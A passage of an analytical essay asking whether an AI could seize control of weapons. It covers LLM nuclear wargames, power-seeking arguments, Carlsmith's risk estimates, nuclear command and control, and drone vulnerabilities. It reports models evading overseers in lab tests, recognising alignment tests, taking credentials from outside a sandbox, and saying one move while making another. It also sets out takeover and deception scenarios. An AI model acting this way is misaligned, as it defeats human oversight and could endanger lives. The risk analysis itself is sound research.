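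The games also do not show what a model would do with real weapons. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. Because models refused in one setting and launched in another, neither result can be assumed to carry over to a military command post. When Li and colleagues asked models about the actual war in the Middle East, the models tended to rate a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as plausible.

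Treating the models as substitutes for human leaders is just as risky. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that imitated human decisions would not capture how strange people are, alone and in groups. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their 380,560 model answers, so more runs would not solve this problem.

The results apply most directly to models that advise people. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice, and automation bias would make the first answer hard to ignore.

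*Position* (Matlin, 2026) recommends using open-ended wargames to stress-test models that influence decisions, but not letting the outcomes shape policy or crisis response without an auditable case that this is safe. This division is sensible because a game can show that a model recommends a nuclear strike when it faces a deadline, which is reason enough to keep it away from such decisions, but even a hundred peaceful games can't show that it will never recommend one.

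The games leave out the hardest part of seizing weapons. The designers gave every model a country, an arsenal and the authority to use it, so no model had to break into a network, obtain a launch code or persuade a crew to obey.

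## What an AI would need in order to seize control of weapons

Unlike the models in the crisis simulations, an AI that seized weapons would be using them without authority. It would have to gain effective control of a weapon or other military system against the wishes of the people entitled to command it, pursue an outcome that no person chose, and keep control long enough to use the system. The AI might already operate the weapon, or it might break into it.

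To seize control of a weapon, an AI would need to be able to decide whether it fires and at what. An agent that only reads a missile battery's maintenance records doesn't have that control. The AI would also have to act against its commanders' wishes, which excludes firing on their orders. It would have to choose the outcome itself, so an agent that breaks into the battery on a foreign government's orders doesn't qualify. Finally, the weapon would have to be loaded, and the AI would have to control it for long enough to use it.

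A seizure would be one kind of loss of control, but official definitions of that term differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, applies it when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. If an agent took over a port's fuel system and engineers regained control an hour later by cutting its power, the incident could meet RAND's definition. It would not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely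 costly.

### Events that resemble a seizure

If a coastal missile battery fires on a friendly ship and nobody in its crew gave the order, an AI may have seized control of the battery, but at least four other explanations would fit the first reports.

The simplest explanation is that the battery's software malfunctioned and mistook the ship for an incoming missile. Maas and colleagues observe that any AI system is prone to performance failures, design flaws and unexpected behaviour. Engineers can test this explanation by running the recorded radar data through the software again. If the software makes the same mistake each time and stops once they correct the fault, they have found a hazard and have no reason to suspect an adversary.

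An enemy may also have hijacked the battery, either by sending a fire command with stolen credentials or by feeding its radar false signals. Even if the enemy used an AI agent for the break-in, it would still have chosen the target itself. The incident is harder to classify if the enemy told its agent only to disable the battery and the agent fired it instead. It would then be much closer to a seizure by the AI, because no person would have decided to fire.

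A third possibility is that the order came from a small group trying to take over the government. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could make this easier. Plotters have traditionally needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. A leader whose AI systems did the same work and obeyed only him would need far fewer people. The paper also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people then trust. A battery with such a loyalty might appear to act on its own while carrying out an order that investigators couldn't see.

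Better alignment, meaning closer agreement between an AI's aims and those of the people responsible for it, would make an AI less likely to seize control. It would not prevent a coup if the AI were aligned with the plotters. The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter on the coup paper argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems in order to take power and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time, which would give a misaligned AI a chance to seize control.

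Finally, the crew may already have given up the decision to fire. Perhaps the software first recommended targets, then fired unless someone vetoed the shot, and eventually fired on its own at night because the battery was short of staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental changes of this kind could erode human influence over whole societies without any openly hostile AI. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which the AI itself undermines human control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The battery example doesn't need that assumption, since the crew could shrink while the software stayed the same. The army could order crews to make the decision again, if it still had people trained to do so.

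### The four premises

For the claim to be true of a particular system, four things must hold at once:

1. The AI can plan and act well enough to take control of the weapon and keep it.
2. It is disposed to do so.
3. It has access to the weapon or can gain access.
4. People fail to stop it in time.

Bengio and colleagues list similar conditions for loss of control in general: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. The fourth premise is worth listing separately because it depends largely on the defenders. For example, a navy can practise disconnecting a compromised launcher without knowing the aims of the AI that might attack it.

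### Capability

The best argument for the first premise is that much of the work is done on computers, where AI agents get quick, clear feedback and are improving fast.

The best objection is that an AI would need many abilities at once to seize control of weapons. Bengio and colleagues list the ability to pursue goals despite obstacles, deceive and persuade people, recognise tests, get around monitoring and keep copies of itself running. An AI would have to combine several of these over a long period in the real world, which they judged in February 2026 to be beyond current systems. Somebody would also have to refuel vehicles and reload launchers.

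Part of that judgement is already out of date. In February, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November, recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though with a success rate of only 50%, and the doubling time had roughly halved. Even at an 80% success rate, the 8-hour horizon in the earlier example is many times longer than half an hour.

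Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably complete every step needed to copy themselves to new computers, but their detailed results are for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. Late-2026 models may not have the same weaknesses. The objection about combining abilities remains more convincing, because long test tasks rarely include defenders who notice an intruder and respond.

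### Disposition

The main argument that an AI would be disposed to seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent that is switched off can't complete any task, and one with more money or computing power can usually do more.

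A small example shows the reasoning behind the mathematical versions. Suppose an agent can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so staying on has a 3 in 4 chance of serving its goals best. With 99 outcomes available instead of three, the chance is 99%.

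*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) develops this reasoning much further. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proves that for randomly chosen goals, the best strategies tend to lead to positions of greater power in many kinds of environment. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings, but also finds that we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. An agent that could take over either a shipyard or a radio network might choose either one, depending on its goals.

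The limit matters less when an agent could gain near-absolute power, because an agent able to bring about any outcome would benefit whatever its goal was. The argument is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent far more capable than any that exists, and least useful when an agent has only a few small opportunities to gain power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument conflates three different claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. The off-switch example supports only the first claim. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away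 with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

His objection is strongest against predictions of global catastrophe. Seizing one missile battery is a much more limited act than taking over the world, so an agent could do it without the extreme disposition that the third claim describes. But the agent would still have to care too little about the people it might harm.

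Training can produce aims that developers didn't intend, at least in simple systems. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry. It put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry plants, and stopped watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. When it was placed where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from such examples about modern language models, which understand a good deal about morality and about what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

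This is good evidence that the model understood the request better than the tomato agent understood watering. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model can answer a question correctly and act differently during a long task. In Payne's nuclear games, for example, models announced one move and made another. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also argues that, because power-seeking often leads to useful results that earn rewards, penalising it when people notice it could teach a model to seek power discreetly.

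In laboratory tests, some models have tried to get around the people and software overseeing them, though they usually failed or somebody noticed. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that oversight of frontier models is getting harder. In November 2026, however, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low.

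Models increasingly recognise tests, and their good behaviour when they suspect one may not carry over to real work. In one of the institute's evaluations, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that this frequent suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Even an AI that sought power would usually have easier targets than weapons. Money, passwords and computing power help with more goals, and acquiring them attracts less attention than seizing a missile battery. Weapons would be most useful to an agent that expected people to use force against it, or to one that already operated weapons and found that an order to stop interfered with its task.

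### Access

The strongest reason to accept the third premise is that armed forces are giving general-purpose models more access. The Pentagon's agreements with seven companies in May 2026 cover AI for secret networks. Bengio and colleagues also expect competition to pressure organisations to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on what an AI can access.

The strongest objection is that an AI needs far more than access to a military network to fire a weapon. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between the importance of the systems an AI works with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions. A model that summarises reports from a missile battery works with an important system, but it may have no channel to the launcher and no permission to send commands. A commander can also require a person to complete a launch by hand, and nuclear forces have further safeguards.

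Permissions limit an AI only if the software enforces them and the AI can't get around them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

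This is a large improvement, but 3.1% could still mean many incidents if a military ran thousands of agents with equally weak barriers. Taking an extra file is also a much smaller step than taking a weapon, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often a model would try to seize one. It does show, with a measured example, why listing an agent's connections isn't enough.

People have more direct control over this premise than over the other three. An engineer can confirm that no cable or radio link connects a computer to a launcher, whereas nobody can yet verify a model's aims by inspecting it.

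### Failure to stop it in time

An AI might seize control of weapons because nobody recognised the emergency soon enough. Somani and colleagues find that governments have no common framework for analysing loss of control and that experts don't agree on its best warning signs. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Company safety policies set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and containment may fail if the AI gains significant resources before anyone notices.

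Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives two more reasons why people might fail to stop an AI. An AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until seeking power became worth the risk of detection. And if an AI gained control of sufficiently destructive weapons, people might decide that fighting it would do too much harm. Under the June 2026 presidential memorandum, the US armed forces couldn't count on a developer to shut off a misbehaving model, so they would have to recognise the problem and act themselves.

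People have many ways to stop an AI that controls a weapon, such as cutting its power, jamming its radio link, withholding ammunition or destroying the launcher. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to give warning before a very damaging one, and he expects people to have strong incentives to prevent it. Defenders can also use AI to search their networks for intruders.

How long soldiers have to retake a seized weapon depends on the weapon. A launcher can fire all its missiles within minutes, so soldiers who recapture it an hour later may be too late. They have a better chance with a stolen drone that needs a new battery after half an hour. The attempts that researchers have observed were clumsy, but this is only partly reassuring because others may have gone unnoticed.

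### Multiplying the premises

In April 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known attempts to quantify an argument of this kind. He estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces humanity's future potential. He split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

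| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
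| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, then raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had always described the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

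The result also depends on when someone does the calculation. An analyst who thinks late-2026 models already satisfy the first two premises would set both to 100%. Carlsmith's other four figures multiply to 9.9%, so the answer would almost double from his original even if the analyst's views on alignment and human responses stayed the same. Someone who thinks current models still lack the necessary abilities would not make this change.

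None of these totals measures the probability that an AI will seize a weapon. The 13.5% for the first four premises comes closer than the 5.1%, but an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage through banks and power grids without seizing a weapon, or seize one missile battery and do far less damage.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that splitting a prediction into stages tends to make the final probability too low, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, which Jeff Kaufman discusses in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which implies about 1.6% for all six. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*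 suggests that the market figure corresponded to something like 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other.

Forecasters can go wrong here in several ways. They may estimate the probability of a late stage without fully imagining a world in which the earlier stages have happened. They may be reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 90%, so each extra stage lowers the total. They may also forget that the outcome could happen by another route.

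Multiplying conditional probabilities is still correct, and one surprising election can't show that every forecast made this way is too low. Carlsmith also warns that using fewer stages can hide how many things must happen for a prediction to come true. As a check, he restated his argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The check is useful but fairly weak, because he already had the first answer in mind.

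The same problem affects the four premises about weapons, because a more capable AI is also better at gaining access and avoiding defenders. If an analyst gives each premise a 30% chance and treats them as independent, the product is 0.8%. Suppose instead that the first premise, that the AI is capable enough, still has a 30% chance, but each later premise has a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. The product is then 6.5%, eight times as high. The numbers are invented, but they show why an analyst shouldn't estimate the premises separately and then multiply them.

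### Five systems compared

Specifying the system helps more than refining the percentages. The table compares five kinds of system against the four premises, with autonomy in a separate column.

| System | Autonomy | Capable enough? | Disposed to seize weapons? | Access | Could people fail to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun | High in automatic mode | No; it tracks and fires | No | Its own gun | The crew can switch it off, perhaps after the first shots |
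| Loitering munition | High | No; it searches for preset signals | No | Its own warhead | It may be impossible to recall, but its flight ends within hours |
| Predictive targeting model | Low | No; it labels or ranks | No | None, unless people connect it to a weapon | They can ignore or disconnect it |
| Advisory language model | Low | Partly; it can plan but can't act directly | Uncertain | Only through people who follow its advice | They can refuse the advice, but may accept it too readily |
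| General agent with network access | Low to high, depending on its settings | Partly, and improving quickly | Uncertain | Whatever people connect, plus anything it can reach from there | Yes, especially if it works fast or keeps copies elsewhere |

The two weapons have the highest fixed autonomy but fall far short of satisfying the claim. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls autonomy in weapons a "half-century-old reality" and cites the US Navy's Aegis combat system, Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy-type munitions. Their autonomy has never enabled them to plan the capture of another weapon.

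A high autonomy rating does not by itself establish any of the four premises. It doesn't show that the system can plan, that its behaviour steers towards control of weapons, or that it can reach any weapon besides its own. The munition comes closest to satisfying the fourth premise, because nobody may be able to stop it after launch. But its operators chose to launch it knowing this, so it hasn't taken control from them.

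A general agent that must ask permission before every command has a low autonomy rating, yet it comes closer to satisfying the premises than either weapon. It can plan, its aims are uncertain, and it may have access to a military network. The permission requirement helps only if the person approving each command understands what the command does. Raising the agent's autonomy would remove that check and make the fourth premise more likely to hold, so autonomy does matter for a system that already comes close to satisfying the other three.

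In an ordinary war, the targeting model could still contribute to many more deaths than the agent, through errors or human decisions. An army that had prepared only for an AI seizing control of weapons would miss them.

### How official bodies rate the risk

US intelligence agencies treat control of AI as important but have not published a probability that an AI will seize weapons. In its 2026 annual threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2026) calls it "essential" that people keep control of the machines and of how they use AI. It also says military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment.

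The AI section gives no likelihood for a seizure, although elsewhere the agencies give specific forecasts, such as that the number of missiles that threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The difference is understandable, since analysts can observe missile programmes but have no past seizures by AI to study. Still, readers can't tell whether the agencies think a seizure is unlikely or haven't estimated its likelihood.

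Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, used stronger language when she presented the assessment to the Senate in March. Her written statement refers to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026), but it gives no example of a machine doing so. Her example of AI in cyberattacks is an extortion operation in August 2025 in which people used an AI tool against governments, hospitals and religious institutions. That example fits her phrase less well than it fits the interpretation in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), which is that the assessment treats AI mainly as a force that shapes the threats from states and terrorist groups, and less as a separate actor.

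Somani and colleagues at RAND call loss-of-control risks "increasingly plausible" and recommend that governments agree on a definition, consider mandatory reporting of incidents and improve international coordination. They also want AI developers to set rules for when to escalate an incident and to practise them. These steps would be worthwhile even if loss of control were unlikely, just as it is worthwhile for a port to prepare for a rare fuel fire.

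The most direct judgement comes from Bengio and colleagues, who concluded in February 2026 that AI systems at the time did not pose "immediate" loss-of-control risks. They describe the likelihood of losing control as uncertain and the potential severity as extreme. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Their view that the risk was not immediate rests partly on agents losing track of long tasks and failing to adapt to unexpected obstacles. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so that part of the judgement needs reassessing.

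## Nuclear weapons as a test of the claim

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive weapons an AI could seize, and governments guard them closely, so they are a hard test of the premise that an AI could gain access to a weapon. An AI could also contribute to a launch without access to the weapons, by influencing the people who give the order.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons, authorise their use and launch them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US system collects information on threats, passes it to the President with advice on how to respond, and sends the President's decision to the forces. It must also prevent unauthorised or accidental use. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space,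 many of which the Pentagon is replacing.

| Step | What happens | Software's part | People and barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a launch; radars track the missile | Picks out launches and predicts where missiles will land | Duty officers watch for faults |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Combines and displays the reports | Officers compare different kinds of sensor |
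| Decision | The President confers with advisers and chooses a response | Helps prepare options in advance | Only the President can authorise nuclear use |
| Authentication | The President proves his identity; a command centre sends a coded order | Encrypts and delivers the order | Crews check the codes against their own |
| Launch | Crews fire the weapons | Runs checks and guides the missile | Officers must act together, on equipment kept off public networks |

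Advisers can argue with the President about a launch order, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they must then transmit it and carry it out. A military aide carries a briefcase, nicknamed the football, which lets the President send an order from anywhere that others can recognise as genuine. The policy wiki PolicyRisk points out that the briefcase can't launch anything by itself.

To fire a US missile without the President, an AI would have to forge an order or bypass the crews. A forged order needs valid codes. Bypassing the crews means reaching launch equipment that has no internet connection and reproducing what several officers do by hand. But these barriers only protect against unauthorized launches. If false information about incoming missiles convinces the President to order a launch, the codes will be genuine and the crews will have no reason to refuse.

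The separation between networks could also weaken. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for a joint command network in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. Integration could give an intruder in the wider network a path to the information that nuclear commanders rely on, though it wouldn't give any program the power to launch.

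### The 1983 alarm and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a malfunction. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust.

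Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the leaders above him might have doubted the alarm too. Still, Geist and Lohn (2018) warn in the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that such a malfunction could lead officials to retaliate against an attack that never happened, particularly during a crisis.

The rarity of real attacks supports Petrov's caution. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. An alarm then has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to about 50%. In a crisis, if officers think the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, a single alarm is also about 50% likely to be real.

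Software that merges several sensors into one assessment could therefore remove a safeguard. Officers might see two confirmations when both depend on the same faulty step in the program. Petrov's case shows the value of a check that doesn't share the sensor's faults. It doesn't prove that only a person could have caught the error, since a late-2026 model might well identify five missiles as an odd first strike, as he did.

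Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviet Union considered an automatic system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would have launched surviving Soviet missiles if it could not contact the political leadership after an attack. The Soviet Union seems to have rejected this in favour of Perimeter, which would automatically pass launch authority to officers in the field but let them decide whether to launch.

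In the usual account, leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and its links to the high command failed, officers in a protected bunker would gain the authority to launch. They could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. According to Russian media reports that Geist and Lohn cite, Perimeter still exists and uses some kind of AI.

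Perimeter has narrow capability and enormous access. It could make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when a warning arrives. But the officers in the bunker would be less able than Petrov to catch a mistake, because without links to Moscow they might be unable to tell whether the capital had been destroyed or communications had failed.

### RAND's study of extinction

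In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

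The headline of The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* is misleading, because the team analysed scenarios and did not play wargames. The article quotes the report at length, however, and lists the three routes to nuclear use that it considers:

- A government deliberately puts AI into the chain of nuclear decisions.
- An AI deceives the people in that chain, either with political messages that make a strike seem necessary or with false technical data.
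- An AI gains unauthorised control at some future time when safeguards are weak, most likely through computer networks.

The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. Vermeer attributes this mostly to the limits of the weapons themselves. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires in the most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Vermeer expects that such an attack would be cataclysmic but that some people would survive.

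RAND's other scenarios were less reassuring. The team couldn't rule out extinction through engineered pathogens. It also found that a few hundred million tons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, although AI's part in this was unclear. Nuclear weapons could add to these dangers if, for example, an attacker released a pathogen and then fired nuclear missiles at the survivors.

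According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction. Firing a single missile would take much less.

| Needed to cause extinction | Needed to fire one missile? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No; any aim that a launch would serve is enough |
| Control of the key physical systems | Yes, but only those for one weapon |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Probably, but only until the launch |
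| The ability to keep operating without human maintainers | No |

A warhead that exploded over a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people and start a war without contradicting RAND's conclusion about extinction. That conclusion depends on the number of warheads and the spread of the world's population, neither of which makes a launch site more secure. It is therefore poor evidence that an AI couldn't seize or trigger some nuclear weapons.

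### The objection that control comes first

Critics of the study argue that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take power. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had gained control of a society could later cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time, for instance by forcing some people to build weapons and use them on the rest.

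RAND's nuclear calculation partly answers this, because it already assumes the AI has every warhead in the world. Control of a society would not make those warheads more powerful, but it would give the AI time to build more and to hunt down survivors. The calculation is therefore of little use for judging an AI that had been in charge for decades.

The Rotterdam comparison also leaves out the German army, which had already overrun much of the country. An AI with a few missiles and no troops would need people to enforce its orders and maintain its computers. It might recruit them with money, threats or lies, but each recruit could refuse or raise the alarm.

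Defenders of the study reply that it deliberately considered only extinction and never suggested that a lesser nuclear war would be tolerable. That is fair to RAND, but it does not answer the critics' main concern. The critics, however, start from an AI that already has control, while the four premises about capability, disposition, access and failure to stop it are meant to test whether an AI would gain control at all. Neither side estimates how likely that is.

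### Misleading or hurrying the people who decide

In 2017, RAND held three workshops with specialists in AI and nuclear security for a study by Geist and Lohn. The specialists were more concerned about an AI that advised people on whether to escalate, with no connection to the launchers, than about malevolent machines. They dismissed the second scenario, which the paper calls "the Hollywood nightmare".

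Geist and Lohn expected that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military wargames better than any person. Commanders would then probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Success at everyday tasks could increase this trust but would not justify it, because there has never been a nuclear exchange from which an AI could learn. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that human advisers lack this experience too.

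An enemy could also corrupt the adviser by hacking it, tampering with its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that thinks it has found a pattern of missile launches the AI will classify as safe. The attacker might then strike first, expecting no retaliation, even if the pattern would not actually fool the AI.

AI outside the command system can also put pressure on leaders. Many states hide nuclear missiles on trucks that keep moving. RAND's calculations suggest these trucks are hard to destroy even with good intelligence. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three large submarine-launched warheads to cover the area one truck could reach after it was last seen. But a government that merely feared an enemy's AI could track its trucks might fire its missiles early to avoid losing them.

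By February 2026, AI was already part of some components of nuclear command. That month the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a roundtable with the Future of Life Institute for more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorts the uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight groups: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Participants thought that using AI for research might be less risky, and that using it to support decisions could carry extreme risks.

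Speed was a particular concern. One panellist argued that delay can help calm a crisis, because slow human channels such as diplomacy leave room for restraint. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. If software cut the time needed to assess a warning from eight minutes to two, the President could use the six minutes saved to talk to the rival government, or the armed forces could come to expect a decision six minutes sooner.

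New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues for using AI to support a President's nuclear decisions. A President with only minutes to decide can't weigh many options, and a decision-support tool might help him compare the military effects and civilian harm of each. This is an advantage if the tool is reliable. In the crisis simulations, however, some models answered the same question with nuclear advice on one run and non-nuclear advice on another. A President with so little time is unlikely to repeat the question and discover the inconsistency.

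The roundtable report also warns of function creep, in which a tool gradually moves into more sensitive work. For example, engineers might introduce a program that predicts which missiles need repair. If planners then started using its scores to choose missiles for a strike, the scores would shape the options that reach the President, although nobody had tested the program for that purpose. The report recommends "firebreaks" that would require new testing and approval at each such step. It also recommends testing people and AI together, since users can still make bad decisions if they misread a good model.

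AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. That may be true of the final choice, but a leader who overrules every recommendation can still be relying on information that software has filtered.

There is also some evidence that military training reduces automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence on the subject from a military population. The result is encouraging about the officers who assess warnings, but less so about the President, a civilian who may have had no such training.

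If an AI deceived a President into ordering a strike, it might have determined the outcome without seizing the weapons in the ordinary sense, since the person entitled to command them would have given the order. An AI adviser with no hostile aim could also lead a President into war through an honest error at the wrong moment.

### Promises of human control

The United States has committed to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a President's decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* traces this language to the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It explains that the phrase has historically meant that people check the information from the command system, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision.

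Congress put the commitment into law in section 1638 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. Under that section, AI must not undermine nuclear safeguards or the authentication of orders. The commitment covers "informing" as well as "executing", so it extends to warning and advice. But it requires only that a person take part in those steps, so an AI can also take part. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would go further and bar AI from any decision to launch.

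In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites this agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty, and gave neither country a way to inspect the other's command system.

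AI Frontiers argues that the two leaders agreed easily because neither would have considered letting an AI decide. The Dead Hand is a reason to doubt that every government would rule this out, since Soviet officials considered automatic retaliation when they feared losing their leaders in a first strike.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports what the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television afterwards. By his account, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons.

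Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and even less specific than Bessent's version. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Under the agreement as Bessent described it, a commander could approve an AI's plan for a major attack after reading it for ten seconds.

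## Drone networks and general-purpose robots as a test of the claim

Nuclear missiles are hard for an intruder to access because states own relatively few of them, keep the launch equipment off public networks and require several people to act together. Armed drones have few of these protections. Armies use hundreds of thousands of them, fly them over radio links and update their software often to keep up with the enemy. An intruder may be able to take over many drones by breaking into one system they all rely on.

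Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each of them. If every drone requires a separate break-in and the attempts are independent, the intruder will get about 10 drones and has almost no chance of getting 50. Now suppose all 1,000 install updates from one server, which the intruder has a 1% chance of taking over. The average is still 10 drones, but the intruder has a 1% chance of getting all 1,000 and a 99% chance of getting none.

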